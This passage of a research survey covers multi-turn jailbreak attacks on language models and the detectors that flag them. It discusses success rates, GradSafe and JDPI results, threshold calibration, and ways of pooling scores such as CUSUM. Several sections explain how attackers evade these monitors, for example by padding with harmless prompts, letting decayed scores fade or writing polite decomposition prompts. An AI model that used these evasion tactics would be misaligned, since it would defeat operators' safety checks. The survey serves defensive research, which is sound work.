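| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

At least ten of the 15 models, including all five Claude models, were more vulnerable to the multi-turn attacks than to single-prompt attacks. All three of Amazon's Nova models were less vulnerable. A model's result on single prompts was therefore a poor predictor of its result in conversation, so an operator needs to test both.

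The evaluation doesn't show how much the extra turns contributed, because the two sets of attacks differed in more than the number of turns. An attacker who can adapt and keep trying should do at least as well as one who sends a single prompt, so the Nova results suggest that the single prompts included requests or tricks to which those models were especially vulnerable. Conley and Chang deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and they caution that their percentages don't indicate how common such failures are in real use.

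The multi-turn figures give the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations. The 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, an average of 4.8 per conversation. The researchers tested the models without the content filters that a finished product might add, so the figures measure how often attacks succeeded against the models alone, not how often a detector would have missed them.

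Crescendo's results show how much such figures depend on the test. It succeeded in 20% of Cisco's attacks, the lowest rate of the five strategies compared, and in about 70% of those in Ozmen and Majumdar's experiments. The two tests used different target models, requests and rules for success. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, does not compare published multi-turn success rates for this reason. It recommends that researchers report the maximum number of turns, whether each attempt starts a fresh conversation, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task.

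*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) argues that much of the apparent advantage of multi-turn attacks comes from repeated tries. A model's replies vary, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If a single prompt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent tries have about a 40% chance of at least one success. A multi-turn attacker who can adapt, backtrack and start again gets many tries, so comparing that attacker with someone who sends one prompt exaggerates the value of the conversation.

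Repeated tries could in principle account for some of Cisco's largest increases. For GPT-5.4, about ten independent tries, each with a 2.7% chance of success, would produce the multi-turn rate of 24.7%. The number needed would probably be higher, because some requests are much harder than others and repeating one that the model almost always refuses gains little. Cisco's comparison can't rule out retries as the cause of the increase, though this calculation doesn't show that they were.

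Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that the number of tries matters. They compared five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, giving each attack the same limits on turns, retries, strategies and exchanges with the target. Some attacks lost much of their advantage and the ranking changed, which shows that a larger budget can make an attack look better. Changing the model that judged success also altered the results substantially. But the study compared multi-turn attacks only with one another, not with repeated single prompts, so its results don't rule out that the conversation itself helps.

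A more direct test is to send the same content both as a single prompt and over several turns. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports attack success rates of 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for the multi-turn versions. This small average difference supports sceptics who doubt that spreading an attack over several turns helps much, although the models tested are now old.

However, the two formats often succeeded on different cases. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% worked only as a single prompt. By contrast, every attack that worked on GPT-3.5 over several turns also worked as a single prompt. The Claude percentages could come from as few as 12 successful attacks, with five working only over several turns and one only as a single prompt, so they may be quite unreliable. If a model's replies vary, the two formats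 are also likely to differ on some cases by chance.

*MultiBreak* (2026) counts only first attempts and still reports more success with multi-turn conversations than with single prompts written for the same harmful goals. This is evidence that retries don't fully explain the higher success of multi-turn attacks. But the comparison groups the conversations by the number of turns a successful jailbreak required, which suggests that they had already worked on some model. If so, the attacker had done some of the search for effective conversations beforehand, which gave the multi-turn attacks an advantage even on their first recorded attempt.

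The evidence suggests that retries explain a substantial part of the reported gain, but it doesn't show that they explain all of it. A fair test would give a single-prompt attacker and a multi-turn attacker the same harmful goals and the same number of messages to the target, then compare how many goals each achieved.

An attacker who retries an openly harmful request gives a prompt-level detector another prompt to score each time. If the detector flags one in five such requests, and its errors are independent, it has an 89% chance of flagging at least one of ten. In practice its errors will be related, since a disguise that gets past it once may do so again, so the true chance is lower. An attacker who relies on context might send only three or four mild prompts, and the detector could have almost no chance of flagging any of them.

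## How well do single-prompt detectors work when run over a conversation?

Two studies have tested this directly, with opposite results on whether including earlier prompts helps. Sheta and colleagues ran the gradient-based detector GradSafe over whole conversations and got their best results by scoring each prompt alone. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* reports that JDPI, which compares distances between embeddings, raised far fewer false alarms when it received the earlier prompts too.

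### How GradSafe scores a prompt

GradSafe scores a prompt by the gradient it produces when paired with the reply "Sure". Safety training teaches a model not to agree to unsafe requests. Xie and colleagues reasoned that making the model agree to any unsafe request would require undoing the same training, so unsafe prompts should produce similar gradients that differ from those of safe prompts.

GradSafe depends on the model's safety training. The researchers measured how well it ranked the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest above the 250 safe ones, on a scale where guessing would score about 0.44. GradSafe scored 0.936 with a safety-trained version of the model Llama 2 and 0.574 with a version that had no safety training.

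Most of a model's parameters have little to do with safety. To find the relevant ones, Xie and colleagues divided the gradient into about 2.5 million rows and columns and compared two unsafe prompts with two safe ones. They kept the rows and columns where the unsafe prompts' average cosine similarity to the unsafe reference exceeded the safe prompts' average by more than 1. This left about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, the safe prompts' gradients in those rows and columns pointed, on average, away from the reference.

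The average gradient of the unsafe examples then serves as a fixed unsafe direction, u. For a new prompt with gradient g, the score is

cos(g, u) = (g · u) / (|g| × |u|)

where g · u is the sum of the products of matching entries. If u = (1, 0) and g = (3, 4), the score is 3/5, or 0.6. GradSafe averages such scores over the rows and columns it kept.

Sheta and colleagues kept this scoring rule and derived a new unsafe direction for Llama 3.1 8B, a later model from Meta. They then varied the text that GradSafe scored.

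### From one prompt to a conversation

Their method discards the model's replies and slides a window over the user's prompts. With five prompts and a window of three, GradSafe scores prompt 1, prompts 1–2, prompts 1–3, prompts 2–4 and prompts 3–5. The conversation's score is the highest of these five. With a window of one, this is the any-turn rule applied to a prompt-level detector. For comparison, the researchers also joined all the user's prompts into one text and scored it once.

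Taking the highest score makes sense if one successful prompt is already a failure, but it gives longer conversations more chances to score high by luck. If every attack had five prompts, every benign conversation had two, and the scores were random, each of the seven prompts in a pair would be equally likely to have the highest score. The attack would therefore have the higher score 5/7 of the time, giving the detector an ROC-AUC of 0.71 even though it detects nothing. A fair test needs attacks and benign conversations of similar length.

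### The test conversations

The main attacks came from Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a collection of 537 successful attacks containing 2,912 prompts, an average of 5.4 per attack. To compile it, Li, Han and colleagues (2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*) had experienced testers converse with models that had extra safety training or, in one experiment, had been through a procedure meant to remove dangerous knowledge. For most of the attacks, each tester had up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer, a second person checked any apparent success, and GPT-4o made the final check.

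MHJ is easier for a prompt-level detector than its name suggests. The testers faced no separate detector, so they had no reason to keep their prompts mild enough to pass one. And about 8% of the successful attacks in the main experiment needed only one turn.

Sheta and colleagues added the 149 successful Crescendo attacks, which they had generated against Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers had two sets of benign conversations. For the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 183 conversations about cooking, travel, hobbies and similar subjects, most of them only two prompts long. The second was a sample of 2,000 WildChat conversations, which they selected to match the lengths of the MHJ attacks. Of these, 740 had two or three prompts, 680 were of medium length and 580 were long.

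The text in *WildChat* is much messier. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected its roughly one million conversations by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. At least one of two automatic classifiers marked 10.5% of the users' prompts as toxic, mostly for sexual content, but only 3.7% were marked by both. The researchers also found nearly 10,000 uses of seven jailbreak prompts circulating online.

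Some of WildChat's supposedly benign conversations are therefore real attacks. Sheta and colleagues found several in their sample and kept them because an operator would meet them in practice. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded WildChat conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit, which suits a study of how chatbots fail ordinary users. But a detector tested on a sample filtered this way would probably raise fewer false alarms than it would in use.

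### What synthetic conversations concealed

GradSafe looked excellent on the synthetic conversations and much worse on the real ones. The researchers chose each threshold on the synthetic set and then applied it unchanged to WildChat:

| Text scored | Benign set | ROC-AUC | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows of three prompts | Synthetic | 0.98 | 8.74% |
| Windows of three prompts | WildChat | 0.76 | 90.85% |
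| All prompts joined | Synthetic | 0.98 | 15.30% |
| All prompts joined | WildChat | 0.74 | 90.65% |

With windows of three, the detector flagged 16 of the 183 synthetic conversations and 1,817 of the 2,000 real ones, so an operator who relied on the synthetic test would have blocked about nine in ten ordinary users.

The table shows two failures. The threshold was far too low for real conversations, which an operator can fix by raising it. The scores of real conversations also overlapped heavily with those of attacks, and changing the threshold can't fix that. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 10% of WildChat conversations, windows of three caught only 40% of the MHJ attacks.

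The results on the synthetic set look better than they should, partly because its conversations are short. The attacks were usually longer, which gave them more chances to get a high score. The set's clean subject matter probably explains much of the rest, but the study doesn't separate the two effects because it has no synthetic conversations matched to the attacks in length.

Attacks mislabelled as benign in WildChat can't explain most of the drop. If a share c of the benign sample were really attacks, with scores distributed like those of the MHJ attacks, the measured ROC-AUC would be (1 − c) × true ROC-AUC + c × 0.5, because one attack would outscore another half the time. For a true value of 0.98 to appear as 0.76, about 46% of the sample would have to be attacks. If the share were 10%, a measured value of 0.76 would imply a true value of about 0.79.

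A different detector failed in the same way in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026). With a threshold of 0.018, taken from one safety benchmark, it flagged all 120 conversations in a sample from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to share. With thresholds of 0.994 and 0.643, taken from two versions of another benchmark, it flagged none of about 1,000 conversations. Neither benchmark was much help in predicting how often the detector would flag ordinary users.

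Sheta and colleagues therefore advise operators to set thresholds on their own benign traffic and to take conversation length into account. WildChat is a better substitute for that traffic than synthetic chats, but it comes from one free service. Creative writing and similar help made up 62% of a sample of its English conversations and coding 7%, so a threshold that suits WildChat may not suit a programming assistant. Newer data aren't necessarily better. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a later version of the collection but, after finding huge spikes in daily traffic, drops everything from September 2024 onward to avoid most of the non-conversational activity.

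### Why more context made GradSafe worse

The next table gives GradSafe's ROC-AUC for three combinations of model and attack, each tested with the same 2,000 benign conversations from WildChat. The researchers derived a separate unsafe direction for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba.

| Text scored | Llama, MHJ attacks | Llama, Crescendo attacks | Qwen, MHJ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt alone | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
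| Windows of two | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Windows of three | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Windows of seven | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All prompts joined | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, GradSafe did best against the MHJ attacks when it scored each prompt alone. It did worse by 0.049 with a window of three prompts (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.064), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

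Even the best setting is too weak to use in a product. Scoring each prompt alone caught 51% of the MHJ attacks at a false positive rate of 10%.

Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution. If only one prompt contains the unsafe request, joining it with the others adds gradient unrelated to the unsafe direction. As a simplified example, suppose the unsafe direction and the risky prompt's gradient are both (1, 0), for a score of 1. If each harmless prompt added (0, 1), joining one would lower the score to 0.71, and joining two would lower it to 0.45. Real gradients don't simply add up this way, because the model processes the joined text as a whole, but unrelated text can still turn the combined gradient away from the unsafe direction.

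Dilution should affect longer conversations most because they contain more unrelated text, and the results fit that prediction. In conversations of seven or more prompts, scoring each prompt alone gave an ROC-AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for scoring all the prompts joined together.

The pattern also held for each of the six attack tactics with enough examples to analyse. With each prompt scored alone, the ROC-AUC ranged from 0.76 for direct requests to 0.90 for injected instructions. Direct requests were surprisingly the hardest to detect, although they should state the harmful goal most plainly. This may be because GradSafe responds to a jailbreak's format as well as its content, but the study doesn't test this.

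The researchers tried three ways to counter dilution, and none improved on ordinary windows of three:

- Subtracting or normalising away a score for the surrounding context lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72.
- Removing gradient directions typical of benign conversations lowered it from 0.78 to 0.70 in a trial with 120 attacks and 120 benign conversations.
- Deriving the unsafe direction from multi-turn attacks lowered it from 0.78 to 0.75, but this trial had only 20 conversations of each kind.

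These results make an easy fix less likely, but they don't show that dilution caused the decline. Testing that would require an experiment that keeps the harmful passage the same while adding more harmless text around it.

*LongGuard* (2026) measures how input length affects guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. As benign filler extended the input from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the share of unsafe inputs that the guard models caught fell from 76% to 25%. When the researchers lengthened the input by repeating the unsafe content instead, the models still caught about 67% at the longest length. Length alone therefore reduced detection somewhat, but benign filler reduced it much more.

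A trained detector can therefore suffer from dilution too, although these inputs were far longer than a typical five-prompt attack. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that even a single harmless, irrelevant document in the context changed some verdicts of the five guard models tested.

### Attacks that left no trace

Scoring each prompt alone worked no better than guessing on the successful Crescendo attacks, and scoring longer windows gave most of these attacks lower scores than ordinary conversations. The attack prompts used neutral, formal language and seldom stated the harmful goal. Many WildChat users wrote emotional or provocative messages, which could look more like attacks than the Crescendo prompts did.

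Length may also have lowered the Crescendo results. The researchers matched the benign sample to MHJ, which averages 5.4 prompts, while the Crescendo attacks averaged 3.1. If all the prompts had random scores, a three-prompt attack would outscore a five-prompt benign conversation 3/8 of the time, for an ROC-AUC of 0.38. But length can't be the whole explanation, because joining all the prompts into one input gives longer conversations no extra chances at a high score, and the ROC-AUC was still 0.32.

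A flaw in the attack data could have hidden this failure. For the 51 Crescendo runs that crashed, Sheta and colleagues had only the original harmful request, stated openly in one prompt. Including those requests raised the single-prompt ROC-AUC from 0.50 to 0.59, so they were right to base their conclusions on the successful attacks alone.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives a stronger example of how artificial attacks can make a detector look better than it is. It tested classifiers that score one prompt at a time on 500 escalating conversations of five prompts each, all generated from templates. One classifier flagged every conversation, usually by the second prompt, because the templates contained wording it could recognise. Another depended heavily on the last prompt, which repeated a known malicious prompt word for word. Without that prompt, it would have missed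 71% of the conversations.

### Why Qwen doesn't fit

On Qwen, GradSafe was only slightly better than guessing at any window length. If dilution were at work, scores would get worse as the text got longer, but they were almost flat for windows of one to seven prompts. Joining all the prompts gave the best ROC-AUC, the reverse of the order on Llama.

This doesn't show that context helps GradSafe on Qwen. Windows of seven had the lowest ROC-AUC, at 0.55, and the joined prompts had the highest, at 0.59, even though the final window contains the same text as the joined prompts when a conversation has seven prompts or fewer. The main difference for those conversations is that the window method also scores the earlier, shorter texts and keeps the highest score. Keeping the highest score could therefore explain much of the reversal.

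The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. At a false positive rate of 10%, scoring each prompt alone caught 14.5% of attacks on Qwen, while joining all the prompts caught 9.7%, about what random flagging would catch.

The simplest explanation is that the unsafe direction contained little useful signal on Qwen, so extra text had little to dilute. Sheta and colleagues suggest that the parameters relevant to safety may be organised differently in the two models. The choice of unsafe examples might also matter. Xie and colleagues found that the detector's performance on Llama 2 varied noticeably between different pairs of unsafe examples, and varied less when they used more examples. An operator would have to retest GradSafe on each model it is meant to protect.

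### What Llama Guard's low score means

Sheta and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3, a successor to Meta's original classifier. Its ROC-AUC on MHJ was 0.45 with windows of three prompts and 0.44 with all prompts joined. On successful Crescendo attacks, its ROC-AUC was only 0.14 to 0.19, which means it usually rated an attack as safer than a benign conversation.

The researchers caution against judging Llama Guard by this result. Meta designed it to check replies as well as prompts, but the test gave it no replies, which contain much of the harmful content in a Crescendo attack. Llama Guard may also have given high scores to sexual or violent WildChat prompts that its policy forbids, and the test would have counted those as errors because every WildChat conversation was labeled benign.

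The result shows that Llama Guard is a poor choice for detecting these attacks from the user's prompts alone, but not how it would perform with the whole exchange. *TRACE* (2026), for example, runs Llama Guard 3 after each reply, giving it the full conversation and an instruction to consider where the user's requests are heading.

### How JDPI uses distance

JDPI is a geometric detector, but unlike CurvaLID it learns directly from examples of harmful and benign text. It starts with an existing model that converts text into embeddings. Contrastive training on pairs of texts then adjusts the model so that the embeddings of two harmful or two benign texts move closer together, and those of a harmful and a benign text move apart. A second stage separates groups of harmful texts from one another.

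The detector then divides the harmful examples into clusters and does the same with the benign ones. The centre of each cluster is a prototype. For a new text, JDPI measures the distance to the nearest harmful prototype, dₕ, and to the nearest benign prototype, d_b, and computes

score = exp(−dₕ/T) / (exp(−dₕ/T) + exp(−d_b/T))

where T controls how sharply the score responds to the difference. If dₕ = 0.2, d_b = 0.6 and T = 0.5, the score is 0.69. If the distances are equal, the score is 0.5. The final version flagged a text at 0.60 or above.

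The test used the TomGibbs dataset, which *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* introduced. It has 4,136 harmful examples, 1,200 completely benign ones and 1,200 "semi-benign" ones, which contain toxic words but have harmless goals, such as preventing abuse. Each example has a single-prompt version and a multi-prompt version. The attacks replace harmful words with innocent ones and spread the key to the substitutions over several prompts. The benign examples follow the same pattern.

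In the replay, adding the earlier prompts lowered the false positive rate from 51.22% to 21.95% and the miss rate from 6.34% to 4.23%. The replay applied the any-turn rule and contained no replies.

### How large was the JDPI test?

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* reports a test set of 896 conversations, of which 568 were attacks and 328 were benign. The four percentages would also fit a test set a quarter of that size, with 142 attacks and 82 benign conversations. However, the paper also reports a false positive rate of 27.13%, which is 89 out of 328, and no whole number out of 82 gives that percentage.

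Using the history therefore prevented 96 false alarms and caught 12 more attacks. The drop in false alarms is large, but the extra catches could easily be due to chance. Several conversations could also share one goal, so the test was less varied than one with the same number of unrelated conversations. The number of conversations in each of the test set's three groups is a multiple of four, which would fit each goal appearing in at least four versions. If so, the test had at most 224 distinct goals.

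Results from five successive rounds of the second training stage help to show which gain is reliable:

| Round | Attacks missed, current prompt | Attacks missed, with history | Benign flagged, current prompt | Benign flagged, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.82% | 4.93% | 58.84% | 27.13% |
| 2 | 17.25% | 8.80% | 28.05% | 18.29% |
| 3 | 6.34% | 5.46% | 57.32% | 24.39% |
| 4 | 1.41% | 4.23% | 67.07% | 37.80% |
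| 5 | 6.34% | 4.23% | 51.22% | 21.95% |

History reduced false alarms in all five rounds but increased misses in two. The reduction in false alarms therefore didn't depend on choosing one favourable version of the detector, although the rounds aren't independent experiments because they share the same test conversations.

Given the conversation history, JDPI flagged none of the 168 completely benign conversations, compared with 29% when it scored only the current prompt. It still flagged 45% of the 160 semi-benign conversations, down from 75%. The history helped JDPI discount toxic words in harmless requests, but often not enough to prevent a false alarm.

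JDPI also had a threshold problem, because the researchers set its threshold on complete single prompts and kept it for the replay, where the detector had several chances to raise a false alarm in each conversation. On complete prompts, the final version flagged 11% of benign examples and missed 10% of attacks. In the replay with history, it flagged twice as many benign examples and missed fewer than half as many attacks. After only the first training stage, it flagged every conversation in the replay.

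### Why did history help one detector and hurt the other?

The two studies used different attacks, benign conversations and detectors, so comparing them can't isolate one cause. Neither team ran its detector on the other's data. Sheta and colleagues compared rankings across all thresholds, while the JDPI study compared errors at one fixed threshold.

How well these detectors work over a conversation probably depends heavily on the attack data. The TomGibbs researchers made each multi-turn attack by dividing a complete prompt into pieces, so no single piece contains the whole request, but joining them restores nearly all of the original. An MHJ attack, by contrast, often includes a prompt that looks suspicious on its own, and joining it to harmless prompts can make it harder to detect.

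The benign data have the same effect. TomGibbs's benign conversations follow the same pattern as its attacks, so many individual prompts give little sign of which group they came from, and the difference becomes clear only over several prompts. WildChat users may change the subject, paste in long texts or return to an earlier question, and their earlier prompts may not help to interpret the current one.

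The third difference is training. JDPI was trained on 624 TomGibbs examples, and the researchers chose its threshold on another 864. Joining the prompts therefore made the input more like the text JDPI was trained to classify. GradSafe compared the joined prompts with a fixed direction and was not trained to recognize which parts of a conversation to ignore.

JDPI's performance on complete TomGibbs prompts depended heavily on training with TomGibbs data. When the researchers instead trained it on WildGuardMix, a broader collection of safe and unsafe prompts, its false positive rate on the TomGibbs prompts was 42%, compared with 11% after training on TomGibbs. They didn't replay the conversations with the WildGuardMix version, so it is unclear whether conversation history would still have helped.

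The effect of history can't come from the TomGibbs data alone. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* tested two systems that asked a language model whether each prompt was harmful, with and without the conversation so far. When both systems used GPT-3.5, history made them miss more attacks:

| System using GPT-3.5 | Attacks missed without history | Attacks missed with history |
|---|---|---|
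| NeMo Guardrails | 45.5% | 62.2% |
| The researchers' own judge | 5.2% | 17.5% |

With GPT-4, neither system missed any attacks in either condition, but NeMo Guardrails flagged 96% of the completely benign conversations. The judge flagged 2% of those and 36% of the semi-benign ones. On the same kind of conversation, history helped JDPI, hurt the two systems when they used a weaker language model, and did not change how many attacks they missed when they used GPT-4.

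Short windows had a clear advantage with Llama but not with Qwen, even though both were tested on the same attacks and benign conversations. Only the model and its unsafe direction changed, so the data can't fully explain GradSafe's pattern either.

Training on whole conversations might overcome dilution, but this is still conjecture. The guard models in *LongGuard* were trained classifiers and still missed unsafe passages among benign text, so training alone does not guarantee success. A direct test would be to train one version of JDPI on single prompts and another on joined conversations, then run both on the MHJ attacks and the length-matched WildChat sample. Running GradSafe, which uses a fixed direction, on TomGibbs would show whether history can help it when the evidence really is spread across the prompts.

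## How should scores from separate turns be combined?

The least compute-intensive way to extend a prompt-level detector to conversations is to leave it unchanged and pool its scores. The detector still scores each prompt alone, and a short formula combines the scores into one number for the conversation. This adds almost no computation and works with any detector that returns a score.

The table applies four pooling rules to three invented conversations of five prompts each. In the first, four prompts score 0.1 and the last scores 0.9. In the second, every prompt scores 0.4, and in the third, every prompt scores 0.1.

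| Pooling rule | One high score | Steady moderate scores | Ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Decayed sum, keeping half the total each turn | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Sum of the excess over 0.2, never below zero | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Each rule needs its own threshold, so values can be compared only within a row. The maximum and the decayed sum rank the conversation with one high score as the most suspicious, while the mean and the sum of excesses rank the steady one highest.

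### The maximum

Taking the highest score amounts to the any-turn rule. It ignores repetition, and every extra turn gives a benign conversation another chance to cause a false alarm. If each benign prompt has the same chance f of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the share of benign conversations flagged over m turns is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

CurvaLID's false positive rate in its main test was 1.6% per prompt. At that rate, the any-turn rule would flag 7.7% of benign five-turn conversations, 14.9% of ten-turn ones and 27.6% of twenty-turn ones. To flag only 1.6% of benign ten-turn conversations, the operator would have to lower the per-prompt rate to about 0.16%, which would make the detector miss more attacks.

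In practice, false alarms are not independent across turns. Someone writing a horror story may set off the detector several times, which concentrates the alarms in fewer conversations. If the false alarm rate is 1.6% at every turn, the share of ten-turn conversations with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 1.6% to 16%.

The same arithmetic applies to stacked defences. *CivicShield* (2026) describes a design for government chatbots with seven layers of protection. It estimates that the layers would together refuse 7.8% of legitimate queries if each could block independently. In the actual design, a flag from one layer raises a running risk score without causing a refusal, which lowers the estimate to below 3%. Both figures come from a model of the system, not from a test.

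### The mean and the decayed sum

The mean has the opposite weakness. Twenty prompts that each score 0.3 have the same mean as one prompt that scores 0.3. Giving later turns more weight doesn't help. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proves that if every score is s, the weighted average is s × (sum of weights) / (sum of weights), which is s. In a trial with nine handwritten attacks, five had suspicious wording in every prompt, but their weighted averages were only 0.3 to 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7.

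The mean score can never exceed the maximum, so at the same threshold it catches nothing that the any-turn rule misses. The mean is more useful with a lower threshold, because averaging evens out chance variation. Suppose benign prompts score 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single score of 0.3 is unremarkable, but the mean of twenty independent scores has a standard deviation of only about 0.045, so a mean of 0.3 is more than two standard deviations above the benign average. The same mean is stronger evidence in a longer conversation, but a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for length.

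A plain sum does grow with repetition, but it also grows in harmless conversations. At 0.05 per prompt, an ordinary user would reach 0.7 on the fourteenth turn. A decayed sum limits this by shrinking the old total before adding the new score:

new total = d × old total + current score

where d is between 0 and 1. If d is 0.5 and every prompt scores 0.4, the total goes from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.7, and a threshold of 0.7 gives an alarm on the third turn. If every prompt scores 0.3, the total approaches 0.6 and never reaches the threshold, however long the attack continues.

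An attacker can also wait for the total to fade. If a prompt that scores zero follows each one that scores 0.4, the total never exceeds 0.54. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes a hard set of decomposition attacks in which every other request is benign and unrelated to the task. Such padding also halves the mean but leaves the maximum unchanged.

### Peak + Accumulation

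Corll's alternative to the weighted average is for firewalls that sit between an application and a language model and have to decide without calling another model. The firewall searches each prompt for fixed text patterns in categories such as attempts to change the model's role or claims of authority. Each category has a weight, and a prompt's score is the sum of the weights it matches, up to 1. The conversation's score is

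highest prompt score + 0.45 × share of prompts with a match + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1) + bonuses

The category term is zero if nothing matches, and the total can't exceed 1. One bonus adds 0.2 when scores rise over at least three turns in a row. Another adds 0.7, the firewall's blocking threshold, when at least three successive pairs of prompts are near-repeats.

If all four prompts in a conversation match a category with weight 0.5, the score is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and the firewall blocks the conversation. If only one of the four matches a category, and that category has weight 0.3, the score is about 0.41 and the firewall lets the conversation continue.

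Corll tested the formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 benign conversations. It caught 534 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 benign conversations (1.20%). All but 66 of the benign conversations came from WildChat and had every turn marked non-toxic, so the false positive rate on unfiltered traffic would probably be higher.

The attack result is weaker evidence than it looks because Corll built 579 of the 588 attacks from suspicious sentences in WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial and benign prompts, and sorted those sentences into the detector's own categories. The test therefore shows that the formula can add up matches when the patterns find them. On SafeMTData, a set of Crescendo-style attacks, the patterns found nothing, so recall was 0%. Corll left that set out of the main results, arguing that text patterns can't detect an attack written in innocuous language.

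Corll may also have used the test data to choose 0.45. Corll reports tuning the factor on a separate validation set, but the tuning results cover 588 attacks and 10,066 benign conversations, the same numbers as the final test, and show the same recall and false positive rate at 0.45. Raising the factor from 0.375 to 0.4 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, because attacks in which every prompt matched a single category of weight 0.3 then reached exactly 0.7. The size of that increase depends on how many such attacks Corll put in the set.

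The formula also keeps part of the weakness it was meant to remove. Its persistence term is the share of prompts that match, so two matches out of two add as much as twenty out of twenty. Harmless prompts lower this share. For example, four prompts that match one category of weight 0.5 reach the threshold in a conversation of nine prompts, but in a conversation of ten the score is 0.68 and the detector misses the attack.

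### Adding up evidence

Statisticians have a more principled way to combine weak signals. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, adds up evidence one observation at a time and stops when the total is high enough to accept one hypothesis or low enough to accept the other. The evidence from each turn is its log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ = log(probability of this score in an attack / probability of this score in benign use)

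If 15% of attack prompts and 10% of benign prompts get a particular score, the ratio is 1.5 and its natural logarithm is about 0.4. Scores that are more common among benign prompts have a negative logarithm.

Wald's test assumes that the whole sequence is of one kind, but a conversation can start innocently and become an attack later. E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, from 1954, handles this by never letting the total fall below zero:

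Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), starting from G₀ = 0

The system raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold h. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies the test to the steps of a model's reasoning, notes that G equals the largest total over all possible starting points. So the defender doesn't need to know when the attack began.

If each attack turn adds evidence of 0.4 and the alarm threshold is 3, the total is 2.8 after seven turns and 3.2 after eight, which triggers the alarm. If ten ordinary turns at −0.4 came first, the total without the reset would be −4 when the attack began, and the alarm would come on the attack's 18th turn instead of its eighth.

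Eight turns is too slow to catch many real attacks. Ozmen and Majumdar's successful Crescendo attacks took 3.3 turns on average. To reach a threshold of 3 by the third turn, the evidence would have to average 1.0 per turn, which means scores about 2.7 times as common in attacks as in benign use. The defender could lower the threshold instead, but that would cause more false alarms.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) cites proofs that no detector can beat a certain limit on average delay at a given false alarm rate, and that Page's test approaches this limit as the allowed false alarm rate falls and delays grow. But a conversation of four or five turns is much shorter than the delays this guarantee covers. The guarantee also requires evidence that is negative on average in benign use and positive on average once the attack begins.

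Padding the conversation with harmless prompts can delay the alarm or prevent it. If a harmless prompt with evidence of −0.1 follows each prompt with evidence of 0.4, the test raises the alarm at turn 19 instead of turn 8. If the harmless prompts have evidence of −0.4, the total returns to zero after each one, so the test never raises the alarm.

### Tests on conversations

In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use CUSUM in a detector that estimates the risk r at each turn. They convert r to log-odds, log(r / (1 − r)), and subtract the average log-odds of benign conversations before adding the result to the total. On XGuard-Train, a collection of multi-turn attacks for which they generated benign conversations on matching topics, they compared the detector with and without this step:

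| Version | Attacks caught | Benign conversations flagged | Average warning before the model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| With CUSUM | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |

Accumulating evidence with CUSUM reduced false alarms by more than 40%, but the detector caught fewer attacks and caught them later. A higher threshold without CUSUM would also have reduced false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show which version is better at the same false positive rate. The risk estimates also came from the internal state of a model that had already processed the earlier turns, so the result doesn't show what CUSUM would add to a prompt-level detector.

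Subtracting the benign average may cause trouble in long chats because it makes the average benign step zero rather than negative. The reset cuts off downward runs and keeps upward ones, so chance alone would tend to raise the total as the conversation went on. Subtracting slightly more than the average would prevent this drift but make weak attacks harder to detect.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) report a much worse result in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They ran CUSUM on 6,000 four-turn conversations in which decomposition attacks targeted six openly available models. Of the 2,526 successful attacks, the monitor flagged 306, or 12.1%. It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474 conversations, or 15.1%, so only 36.9% of its alarms were for successful attacks. They conclude that the individual prompts were too polite to produce the upward drift that CUSUM requires.

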